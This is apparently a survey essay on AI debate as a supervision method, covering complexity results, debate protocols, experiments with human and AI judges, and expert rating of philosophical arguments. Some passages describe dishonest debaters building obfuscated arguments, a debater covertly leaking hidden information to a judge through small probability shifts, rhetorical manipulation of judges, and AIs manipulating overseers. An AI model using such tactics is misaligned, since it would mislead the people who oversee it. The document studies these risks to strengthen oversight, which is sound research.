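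In a dispute about hedonism, the opponent plays *m*, the argument that people would refuse the experience machine. The proponent answers with *b*, the argument from status quo bias, and the opponent replies with *r*, which no argument attacks. The proponent withdraws, starts again, and answers *m* with *u*, the argument that intuitions about far-fetched cases are not evidence. Only *v* attacks *u*, and because *u* also attacks *v*, *v* counts as already answered under the rules, so the opponent has no move left and loses.

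Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that the proponent wins exactly when some admissible set contains the view. Bad moves, like playing *b* here, can lengthen a dispute but can't change who wins. If the proponent plays well, the dispute takes two moves for each argument that the smallest defence adds to the view, so defending hedonism takes only two moves. So when a view is defensible, the game gives the judge no more than a certificate would.

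Refuting an indefensible view can take far longer. In one example, the view is that a two-variable formula is true, although its four clauses rule out all four assignments. The opponent needs 15 moves to win. Any such dispute translates into a formal proof, of about the same length, that the formula can't be satisfied. These proofs can't use the cut rule, which lets a reasoner prove a lemma once and then reuse it. Without that rule, some formulas have only exponentially long proofs. So in some graphs, every dispute that refutes the view is exponentially long.

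Rules that allowed lemmas might shorten some of these disputes. But Dunne and Bench-Capon think it unlikely that any reasonable protocol could always finish in polynomially many moves, because NP and coNP probably differ. If the transcripts were always short and easy to check, they would serve as the certificates that coNP-complete problems probably lack.

Proposals for AI debate avoid this obstacle by relying on weaker evidence than a proof of the verdict. The transcript only has to show that a capable opponent, rewarded for winning, failed to win.

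### When the two sides know different things

That evidence is weaker if the opponent can't find its best move. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) studies disputes in which each side has private knowledge. In its opening example, a murder suspect says that the ID card found near the scene had been stolen. The suspect later claims to have been at a facility at the time of the murder. Nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the prosecutor can use the alibi to refute the theft story.

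In the formal version, each player holds private rules of inference, and playing a rule makes it available to both sides. In one example, a player wins by playing a single rule but loses by adding two more, because the extra rules give the opponent a missing premise. In another, a player wins only by playing all of its rules. Deciding whether any selection of a player's rules would establish its thesis on the current turn is NP-complete, although a program can compute in linear time what a given selection establishes.

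An honest AI could therefore know everything it needs to win and still fail to find the right combination. The game also rewards an AI for withholding true considerations that would help the other side. The judge then depends on the other AI already knowing them.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debates. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the winner. Their central claim is that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. They regard whether this is true as an empirical question whose answer may vary between subjects, but support the claim with an analogy to complexity theory in which an efficient program replaces the human judge.

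A three-move debate about the incomplete graph from earlier illustrates the analogy. The judge doubts whether *q* belongs in the graph and whether *u* attacks *v*. The proponent claims that these doubts can be settled so that every preferred extension contains hedonism.

1. The proponent settles the doubts by including both *q* and the attack.
2. The opponent names an admissible set that supposedly can't be extended to include hedonism, say {*v*}.
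3. The proponent extends it to {*q*, *b*, *v*, *h*}.

The judge checks that both sets are admissible and that the second contains *h* and everything in the first. The opponent could have named {*u*}, but the proponent would have answered with {*q*, *b*, *u*, *h*}. If the proponent had left *q* out, the opponent could have won by naming {*v*}, because defending *h* would then require *u*, which conflicts with *v*.

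The proponent's claim has the form "there exists a graph such that for all admissible sets there exists a suitable extension". Claims of this form belong to Σ₃ᴾ, the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the debate, the proponent chooses the graph, the opponent chooses an admissible set, and the proponent replies with an extension. A written certificate might need a separate reply to every admissible set, but the judge of the debate reads only the reply to the set that the opponent considers most damaging.

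Each further move adds a quantifier, and with it another level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play before an efficient judge gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as a series of alternating quantifiers, which correspond to the debaters' moves.

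One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If a proponent says there are 78,500, it must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. These two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong count, the proponent splits that half in turn, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would take about 330 rounds.

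To play this way, the opponent has to know which half contains the error. The theorem assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power, and therefore that the opponent knows this.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Because real AIs have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can sometimes quickly produce an argument that an equally capable opponent can't refute quickly. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Beth Barnes with pointing out the problem in 2020.

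For example, an AI might claim that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two 1,000-digit primes. The AI divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts that each range contains no factors of the number. At least one of these assertions is false, but an opponent who could reliably find the false one could factor the number by repeating the process. The dishonest AI may not know where the error is either. In this case, the judge can reject the argument without locating the flaw because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but conceptual questions rarely have such a test.

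The judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent suspects is flawed, because an opponent can claim to suspect a flaw in a sound argument too. But a real flaw can be hard to locate. Nearly everyone who hears Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake the tortoise is sure that it fails, but philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about which step is wrong.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

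*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with the problem by limiting debate to questions that a step-by-step procedure could settle in polynomially many steps if it could consult human judgement along the way. The proponent writes out a run of the procedure. Each step should follow from earlier ones, so the opponent can check it directly and stop the debate at the first error. The judge then examines only that step. The honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

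*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the rules for a version of the protocol that uses probabilities, because people may answer the same question differently. At each step, the proponent states how likely a "yes" is, and the two AIs jointly generate a random number that determines which answer the debate continues with. If the opponent disputes a probability, the judge samples answers to that question. The sample size depends on how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. Even in the mildest case that the theorem covers, the formula requires over 19 million samples. This figure comes from a worst-case proof, and far fewer might be enough in practice, but nobody could run the protocol as stated with a panel of philosophers.

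Many questions are too large to write out in this way. In the prover-estimator protocol of 2025, one AI breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Li and colleagues explain that the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments when the breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims don't change the verdict. However, its guarantee holds only on average over many questions. It also guarantees only that the opponent has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy, and that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways.

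Their own protocol, from October 2026, removes both limitations for the same class of questions. In their main example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the proponent asserts that 66 do and the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 assertions are false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random will hit a false one at least a quarter of the time, without knowing where the errors are. If the proponent asserts that only 50 papers support the claim, one error can reverse the verdict, and a random pick may find it only one time in 50. The rules let the opponent object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the proponent then loses.

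The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that can be assigned to the sub-claims so that every set of errors that would reverse the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. The opponent picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so it finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

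The AIs then break down the chosen sub-claim in the same way, and repeat this for *d* levels, until the judge settles a single question at the bottom. If the original claim is false, it fails this check with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1/64, so after 293 repetitions the judge has at least a 99% chance of catching a false claim. Checking everything would mean settling 99³, or 970,299, questions.

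| Protocol | Questions covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Everything in PSPACE, if the AIs have unlimited computing power | Optimal play gives the right answer |
| Doubly-efficient (2023) | Those that a written-out procedure of polynomial length can settle | The honest side can win, even against an exponentially stronger opponent |
| Prover-estimator (2025) | Those with a stable breakdown into sub-claims | Right on average, with a winning reply to each dishonest strategy |
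| Instance-optimal (2026) | Those with a stable breakdown into sub-claims | Right with high probability on every question, and honest play wins whatever the other side does |

Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given breakdown, no protocol can do substantially better if it can only access human judgement by asking questions. Classical complexity theory has stronger methods that examine the procedure answering the questions. Li and colleagues find it implausible that these methods could be adapted to people, since that would require something like reading the code that implements human judgement. They leave open whether relaxing the restriction in another way could lead to better protocols.

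Whether this protocol would help with philosophy depends on the form of the argument. In a deductive argument that needs all its premises, one false premise undoes the conclusion, so the sensitivity equals the number of premises. It is 3 for the three-premise version of *m* and 40 for a 40-premise argument. If each of those 40 rests on 40 more, the protocol leaves the judge with as much work as checking them all. A view that faces 20 independent objections, each with one reply, has a sensitivity of 20, because every reply has to work. A refutation by a single counterexample has a sensitivity of only 1, since the judge just has to examine that case.

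Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying people should distrust an argument that fails if any one of many fuzzy judgements is wrong. I think that is right for long arguments, because someone who is 95% sure of each of 40 independent premises should be only about 13% sure that all are true. But the restriction would also exclude a sound argument of that form.

### What else the judge learns

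Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can influence the judge's views on other questions. Holland and colleagues describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. An AI that wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can win honestly using evidence chosen to point towards neglect. The judge then forms a view about the cause of the damage, which nobody has debated.

They analyse this effect in the doubly-efficient protocol. The proponent knows a hidden yes-or-no fact and shifts every probability it reports slightly up if the answer is yes and slightly down if it is no. If the shifts are small enough, an honest opponent has no grounds to object and the verdict hardly changes. But over many steps the shifts reveal the answer, much as many tosses reveal that a coin is slightly biased. The information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of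 the shift, until the answer is almost fully revealed.

One proposed partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a consistent drift over many steps as well as an error in a single step. Quadrupling the number of steps examined halves the smallest drift the opponent can expose, but it gives the judge more work. The remedy also detects only drift from an average, and the choice of examples in a philosophical debate has no such average. Two AIs could debate hedonism honestly while one of them illustrates every point with a machine that suffers. The judge might reach a sound verdict about pleasure but also come to believe that AI systems are conscious.

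The theorem measures how much information the transcript carries. It doesn't show that judges notice or believe that information, but the original protocol doesn't check whether the hidden message is true.

### When the last question is an intuition

All these protocols end with the judge answering a small question. The rules settle that question in Go, and a quick test settles it in the debate about primes. A debate about hedonism may end with *u* against *v*, and the judge must then decide whether intuitions about far-fetched cases are evidence. That question is no smaller than the original one about pleasure. The AIs could break it down by asking how often such intuitions have proved right, but deciding whether an ethical intuition proved right takes another ethical judgement.

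The theorems avoid this difficulty because formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their own model, in which a person questions a single AI, allows people to make mistakes but excludes statements without a definite truth value. Philosophers disagree about whether "pleasure is the only good" has one.

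Someone could accept the definition but interpret the verdict of an honest debate as the result of applying an agreed procedure to people's actual judgements. For example, if 70% of people share an intuition, the doubly-efficient protocol can use that figure. Perhaps nothing better is available on a question with no accessible ground truth. But this interpretation wouldn't reassure a philosopher who thinks the common intuition is mistaken, because the protocol would only count that philosopher among the other 30%.

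Disagreements about values are easier to handle. Judges who rank safety and privacy differently can reach opposite verdicts on quarantine without either making a mistake. The AIs could instead debate which rankings support quarantine, and that question has a definite answer once everyone accepts the graph.

People can also judge small questions unreliably. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and a claim must pass 20 checks, a true claim passes all of them only about 36% of the time. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

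The judge's errors do further damage when AIs learn from the verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know the judge's standard and have to infer it from the verdicts. The paper constructs problems that an AI can learn with *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but where *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the learner's error rate can fall to that of the labels, but here it may never fall to that of the judge.

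Lechner and colleagues also find cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments that let them learn the most about the judge's standard from the verdicts, even when those arguments wouldn't win.

### Experiments with judges

Experiments on debate mostly use questions with known answers, so that researchers can measure accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, who judged claims about little-known science and technology. They chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when only one AI argued, for either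 the true or the false answer.

Guessing would give 50%, so the debates took people from somewhat worse than chance to somewhat better. Accuracy started low partly because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Taking a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When copies of the same model deliberated as a group, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs.

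*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, neither condition held and the critic made no difference.

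A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect. This suggests that the long alternations in the theory matter little for problems like these, where a critic can point to an input on which the program fails. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to subjects without such tests. In philosophy, it would be hard even to show that the critic is better than the judge.

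Earlier experiments support this. According to the survey by Carro and colleagues, debate helps when the AIs can quote from a text that the judge can't see, but without that advantage it doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Two AIs debating the experience machine have no such text to quote. They may know more of the literature than the judge, but the literature doesn't contain an agreed answer.

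*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style alone can sway people. AIs debated who was guilty in four detective stories, and the researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early piece of information meant to anchor the judge. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This happened whether that side was accusing the real culprit or an innocent person. The experiment was too small to show which technique worked. The figure may also overstate the typical effect, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

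Liu and colleagues needed to know the culprit only to measure accuracy, not the shift. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with debates about hedonism or free will, changing only how the arguments are presented. A large shift would show that the verdicts depend on something other than the arguments. A small shift wouldn't show that the verdicts were right, since judges can be consistently wrong.

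## How well people and models judge philosophical arguments

Certificates and extensions depend on the graph. To build it, someone has to find the arguments in what people have written and then decide which attacks succeed, for example whether *b*, the appeal to status quo bias, defeats *m*.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues start from the thesis that, on conceptual questions, people can evaluate arguments more easily than conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about trolley cases, or that it breaks down when infinite amounts of value are at stake. Whatever we think of utilitarianism, we can see that both objections are sensible, that the first is more central, and that the second becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice was only discussing finite cases. As this last point suggests, they expect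 an argument to be easier to rate in the context of what others have already said.

The paper's dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, usually taking 5 to 15 minutes when the texts were short. The paper was finished in September 2025 and posted in July 2026.

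| Scale | What the rater has to decide |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
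| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The product of centrality and strength measures how much damage a critique does. If it is 0.25, someone who found the position compelling should become 25% less confident in it. For example, suppose someone argues that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. It lowers the probability of Z from 75% to 50%, a reduction of one third, so its centrality is 1/3.

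An argument graph can't represent partial damage, because one argument either attacks another or doesn't. Anyone who turns these ratings into a graph has to choose a cutoff, and a critique that does moderate damage then counts as either fatal or harmless.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible:

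1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 only reports a belief, and somebody can report a moral belief without making a moral claim, as historians do when they write that the Romans thought slavery was permissible.

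According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in premise 2, because that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique a score of 0.9. Its written reasoning included the correct reply to the critique, that premise 1 describes what someone believes, but still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. They found that techniques such as showing a model worked examples led to more thorough reasoning and prevented some of these mistakes.

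Both critiques conclude that the argument doesn't bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", so a judge who looked only at their conclusions couldn't tell them apart. If Opus 4 had drawn the graph, it would have included an attack that fails. The verdict on this position would still have been right because of the second critique, but a critic can make the first critique's mistake about any argument that only reports a moral belief.

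### How far experts agree

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings using a loss that averages the differences between them, so 0 means perfect agreement. The overall score usually accounts for half of the loss and the other scales for the rest. The table shows how far three other raters and OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the models, were from Cooper's first ratings.

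| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

These experts therefore disagreed with Cooper noticeably, but less than GPT-5 did. To find out whether the disagreements would persist after discussion, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, never just because others disagreed.

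The raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. Many of the large disagreements arose because raters had interpreted a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

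Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned the view that only interference by others can make people unfree, so a lack of money or ability can't. It compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth, and says it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. Rating arguments narrowed the disagreement to a single intuition but couldn't resolve it. The raters' disagreement resembles the dispute between *u* and *v* about intuitions in the experience-machine debate.

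The last concerned a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Raters disagreed about how far anyone proposing this must already have considered and accepted the loss of that freedom.

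Raters face a related problem when a critique relies on a view that has well-known objections. One example is a critique of the position that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. On this view, the choice isn't bad for the deaf child, who would otherwise not have existed. A rater could score this critique at face value, or lower the score because of the objections to that view. The raters tried to balance these two approaches but didn't always agree on how. With an argument graph, they wouldn't have to choose. They could record the attack at face value and add the objections as separate arguments, and the graph's semantics would determine which arguments are accepted.

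It isn't clear how far the results support the original thesis. The raters didn't apply the same scoring to conclusions, so we can't tell how much more they would have disagreed about those. There were also only six raters, and they were probably like-minded, since four created the dataset and the other two helped with it. People who discuss something for hours may also come to agree for reasons other than the arguments, whatever their instructions. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

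### How models compare

A simpler test is whether a model can tell which of two critiques of the same position is better. Cooper and colleagues weight each error by how far apart the expert rated the two critiques. GPT-5's weighted error is 0.080, a little under half the 0.173 from random guessing. More capable models generally did better.

Letting models reason for longer before answering didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.1's error went from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 0.02. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

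These scores may overstate how well the models judge critiques. The long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and those written by models are disproportionately weak, so a model could score well by recognising who wrote a critique. However, the researchers deliberately included critiques on which the best model judges had disagreed, which makes the dataset harder than an ordinary sample.

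All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest newer test uses AI safety research proposals, which are also hard to judge because nobody can look up which one is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

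Before the discussion, researchers agreed with those from another pair on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. After it, agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers said they held with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals with a strong preference and a gap of at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

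Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Nearly all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though those two were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Because there are so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The task may have been harder than it needed to be. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 apparently wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both the people and the model may have lacked the time or information to form a considered opinion. The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, so they don't show which project would have succeeded.

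GPT-5 came fairly close to the experts on critiques, while much newer models barely beat chance on proposals. Critiques may be easier to judge because they address a stated position, so the judge can check whether the objection applies to it, whereas the value of a proposal depends on everything that might happen in the project. This would fit the idea that arguments are easier to judge in context. But the tests also differ in subject, scoring and kind of text, so the comparison is weak evidence.

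### Finding the arguments in a text

Someone has to extract the arguments from ordinary prose before anyone can rate an attack. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving a language model a series of small tasks. The model lists the statements that matter to the argument, picks out the main conclusion, and finds the statements that support or attack it. It then looks for statements that support or attack those, and so on.

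The system was tested on 42 arguments from a textbook, some of them philosophical. It found the right conclusion in 92.5% of cases, but only 73% of the textbook's statements. Among the textbook statements it found, it got 80.6% of the links right. The arguments were short, averaging 332 characters.

One of the examples is David Hume's argument that nobody can prove that any being exists. Hume says that we can prove something only if denying it implies a contradiction, that nothing we can distinctly conceive implies a contradiction, and that we can conceive of any being as not existing. The system's diagram adds a premise that Hume left unstated: whenever we conceive of a being as not existing, we conceive it distinctly. This addition is useful because a critic could accept everything Hume wrote and still reject that premise. It also shows how much an argument's apparent strength depends on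 the person or program drawing the diagram, since a careless addition can make a good argument look weak.

The system did much worse on longer texts. In a standard collection of student essays, it scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding links between statements. This score combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of correct links that the system reports. It was so low mostly because each statement had to begin and end exactly where the human annotators had decided. But even when the system was given the annotators' statements, it scored only 22.9. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that results varied considerably when they ran the system on the same text more than once.

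The system doesn't allow cycles in its finished graphs. That works for a single author's argument, but not when *u* and *v* attack each other. Unless the system merged the arguments, one of the two attacks would be missing, as in a discussion thread.

### Letting a formula combine the judgements

Once a model has found the arguments and attacks, either the model or a program could judge the whole debate. Recent experiments mostly use gradual semantics, which give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Under a common rule called DF-QuAD, if an argument has attackers and no supporters, we find its final strength by multiplying its starting strength by one minus the strength of each attacker.

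If we consider only the chain in which *r* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *m* and *m* attacks *h*, and every argument starts at 0.5, then *r* stays at 0.5 because nothing attacks it. *b* gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, *m* gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and *h* gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.375), or about 0.31. The case against hedonism therefore ranks above hedonism, which agrees with the grounded extension of this chain, where *m* is accepted and *h* is rejected. But *b* still lowers the score of *m* here, while in Dung's approach *r* defeats *b* and removes its effect completely.

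Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether models would rank arguments in the same order as QuAD, an earlier version of this rule. The models saw the arguments in a debate but not which ones attacked or supported which. With a simple prompt, the average correlation with QuAD's ranking was 0.11 on debates from an online encyclopedia, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.46. The models did worse on longer debates. The researchers tested one model further by reordering the arguments without changing those relations, and it usually did worse, which suggests that it relied partly on the flow of the conversation.

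The models were mostly from 2024, so the numbers are out of date. The numbers also don't directly measure good judgement, because the formula started every argument at 0.5, however plausible it was. A model that ranked a silly but unanswered argument low would have scored worse for it.

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models agree with one another. When six models each ranked all the arguments in a debate, the average correlation between their rankings was about 0.3. When each model instead scored how strongly each argument attacks every other argument, and a formula turned those scores into a ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.6. This supports the idea that small judgements are more reproducible than verdicts on whole debates. But some of the gain may come from averaging, since a debate with 40 arguments has 1,560 ordered pairs and errors in individual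 scores can cancel out.

The agreement is also weaker than it looks for anyone who needs a graph of definite attacks. In one debate about breaking up technology monopolies, some models reported an attack of at least some strength for 95% or more of the pairs, and others for only 50% to 65%. If the 20 arguments were evenly divided between the two sides, only 53% of the pairs were of opposing arguments, so the first group of models must have reported attacks between many arguments on the same side. When Misra and colleagues kept only the strong attacks, the graphs still differed visibly between models, so the answers to questions such as whether an argument can be defended could depend on the model.

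Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. Misra and colleagues say that their scores measure only how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, not its truth or persuasiveness.

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) compared a formula with a model's own reading of the same arguments. They used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real debates, such as whether a reply changed someone's mind online, which side won over more of an audience, or who won a US Supreme Court case. A language model wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view and estimated how strong the arguments and the links between them were.

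| How the answer was reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A second model predicts the outcome from the debate itself | 76.99% |
| A model reads the generated arguments as text | 73.92% |
| A model reads them with the graph, the strengths and the second model's prediction | 75.07% |
| DF-QuAD, starting from a neutral 0.5 | 74.75% |
| DF-QuAD, starting from the second model's prediction | 78.41% |

The formula's best result is 4.5 points above that of a model reading the arguments as text, but much of this lead comes from starting with the second model's prediction. With a neutral start, the lead is 0.8 points. The fairer comparison is with the model that also received the graph and the prediction, which the formula beats by 3.3 points. Calculating a result from the graph therefore worked better than asking a model to consider the graph.

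The whole procedure got only 31 more of the 2,186 questions right than the second model's prediction did alone. It helped most when that prediction was uncertain. When the prediction was at least 80% confident, the procedure corrected 25 errors and introduced 33 new ones. Dung's cautious standard did less well on these debates. When Han and colleagues told a model which arguments were in the grounded extension and how credible each one was, its accuracy was 75.39%.

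The correct answer in this experiment is the side that won, so a fallacy that swayed the audience counts in favour of the side that used it. Someone judging an AI's argument about hedonism wants to know whether people *should* find it convincing, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

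## Proposals for overseeing AI philosophy

If no score shows whether people should find an argument convincing, an overseer needs some other reason to trust an AI's philosophy. The main proposals are to train AIs to reason as people would on reflection, to let trusted AIs grade their successors, to study philosophical method first, and to give human authors priority. These proposals rest on different assumptions about judging arguments and leave the overseer with different claims to check.

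### Reasoning that people would endorse

Philosophers often test a concept on unfamiliar cases. For example, they ask whether the person in a Gettier story has knowledge, then revise the definition or the intuition until the two agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that AIs will have to extend concepts such as honesty in a similar way, often in situations that no person has faced. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

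Human-like philosophy is the kind that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith prefers this term to "correct philosophy" because some questions may have no single correct answer. One such question may be whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, but people could still care that an AI answers it as they would on reflection. An AI must be both able and disposed to do this kind of philosophy. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to acquire the ability by default, so he worries more about the disposition.

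In Carlsmith's view, people don't have to settle ethics or the nature of consciousness before they build advanced AIs. They need AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing everyone or escaping from a lab is unacceptable. An AI can ask for guidance on many harder questions, and most philosophical mistakes are not permanent disasters. Carlsmith would therefore first build AIs that avoid the obvious catastrophes, then use them to help with the subtler questions.

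Overseers can't put off dealing with manipulation, because those first AIs could already manipulate the people they work with. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it's harder to say whether emotional rhetoric is. Asking people may not help if the AI can predict that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no. An overseer could give each wording to a separate group. If the groups' answers differ, neither answer is good evidence of what people would endorse on reflection.

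Suppose an AI says that a persuasive message is not manipulative. If it means only that somebody could defend the message, it can present an admissible set for a program to check. But almost any message has some defence. A stricter overseer could require every defensible position to clear the message, which is a for-all-exists question under preferred semantics. Or the overseer could block a message whenever an objector presents a defensible position that condemns it. The objector's position is easy to check, but this rule would also block many harmless messages, since somebody can usually defend the charge that emotional rhetoric is manipulative.

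None of these checks tests for endorsement on reflection, which argument graphs don't record. For that, Carlsmith wants developers to collect excellent examples of philosophical reasoning and have the best human judges assess work they couldn't have produced themselves. AI assistance would then help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone, and researchers would study how AIs behave when they reflect. Carlsmith admits that ethics may be especially hard to evaluate. Evaluators can grade a forecaster on short-term predictions, but they have no such feedback for an ethical theory.

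The proposal would need to show that evaluators' verdicts predict what people conclude after much longer reflection. Researchers could begin with a modest version of this test, measuring how well an evaluator's quick ratings of critiques predict the ratings that Cooper and colleagues' experts reached after discussion.

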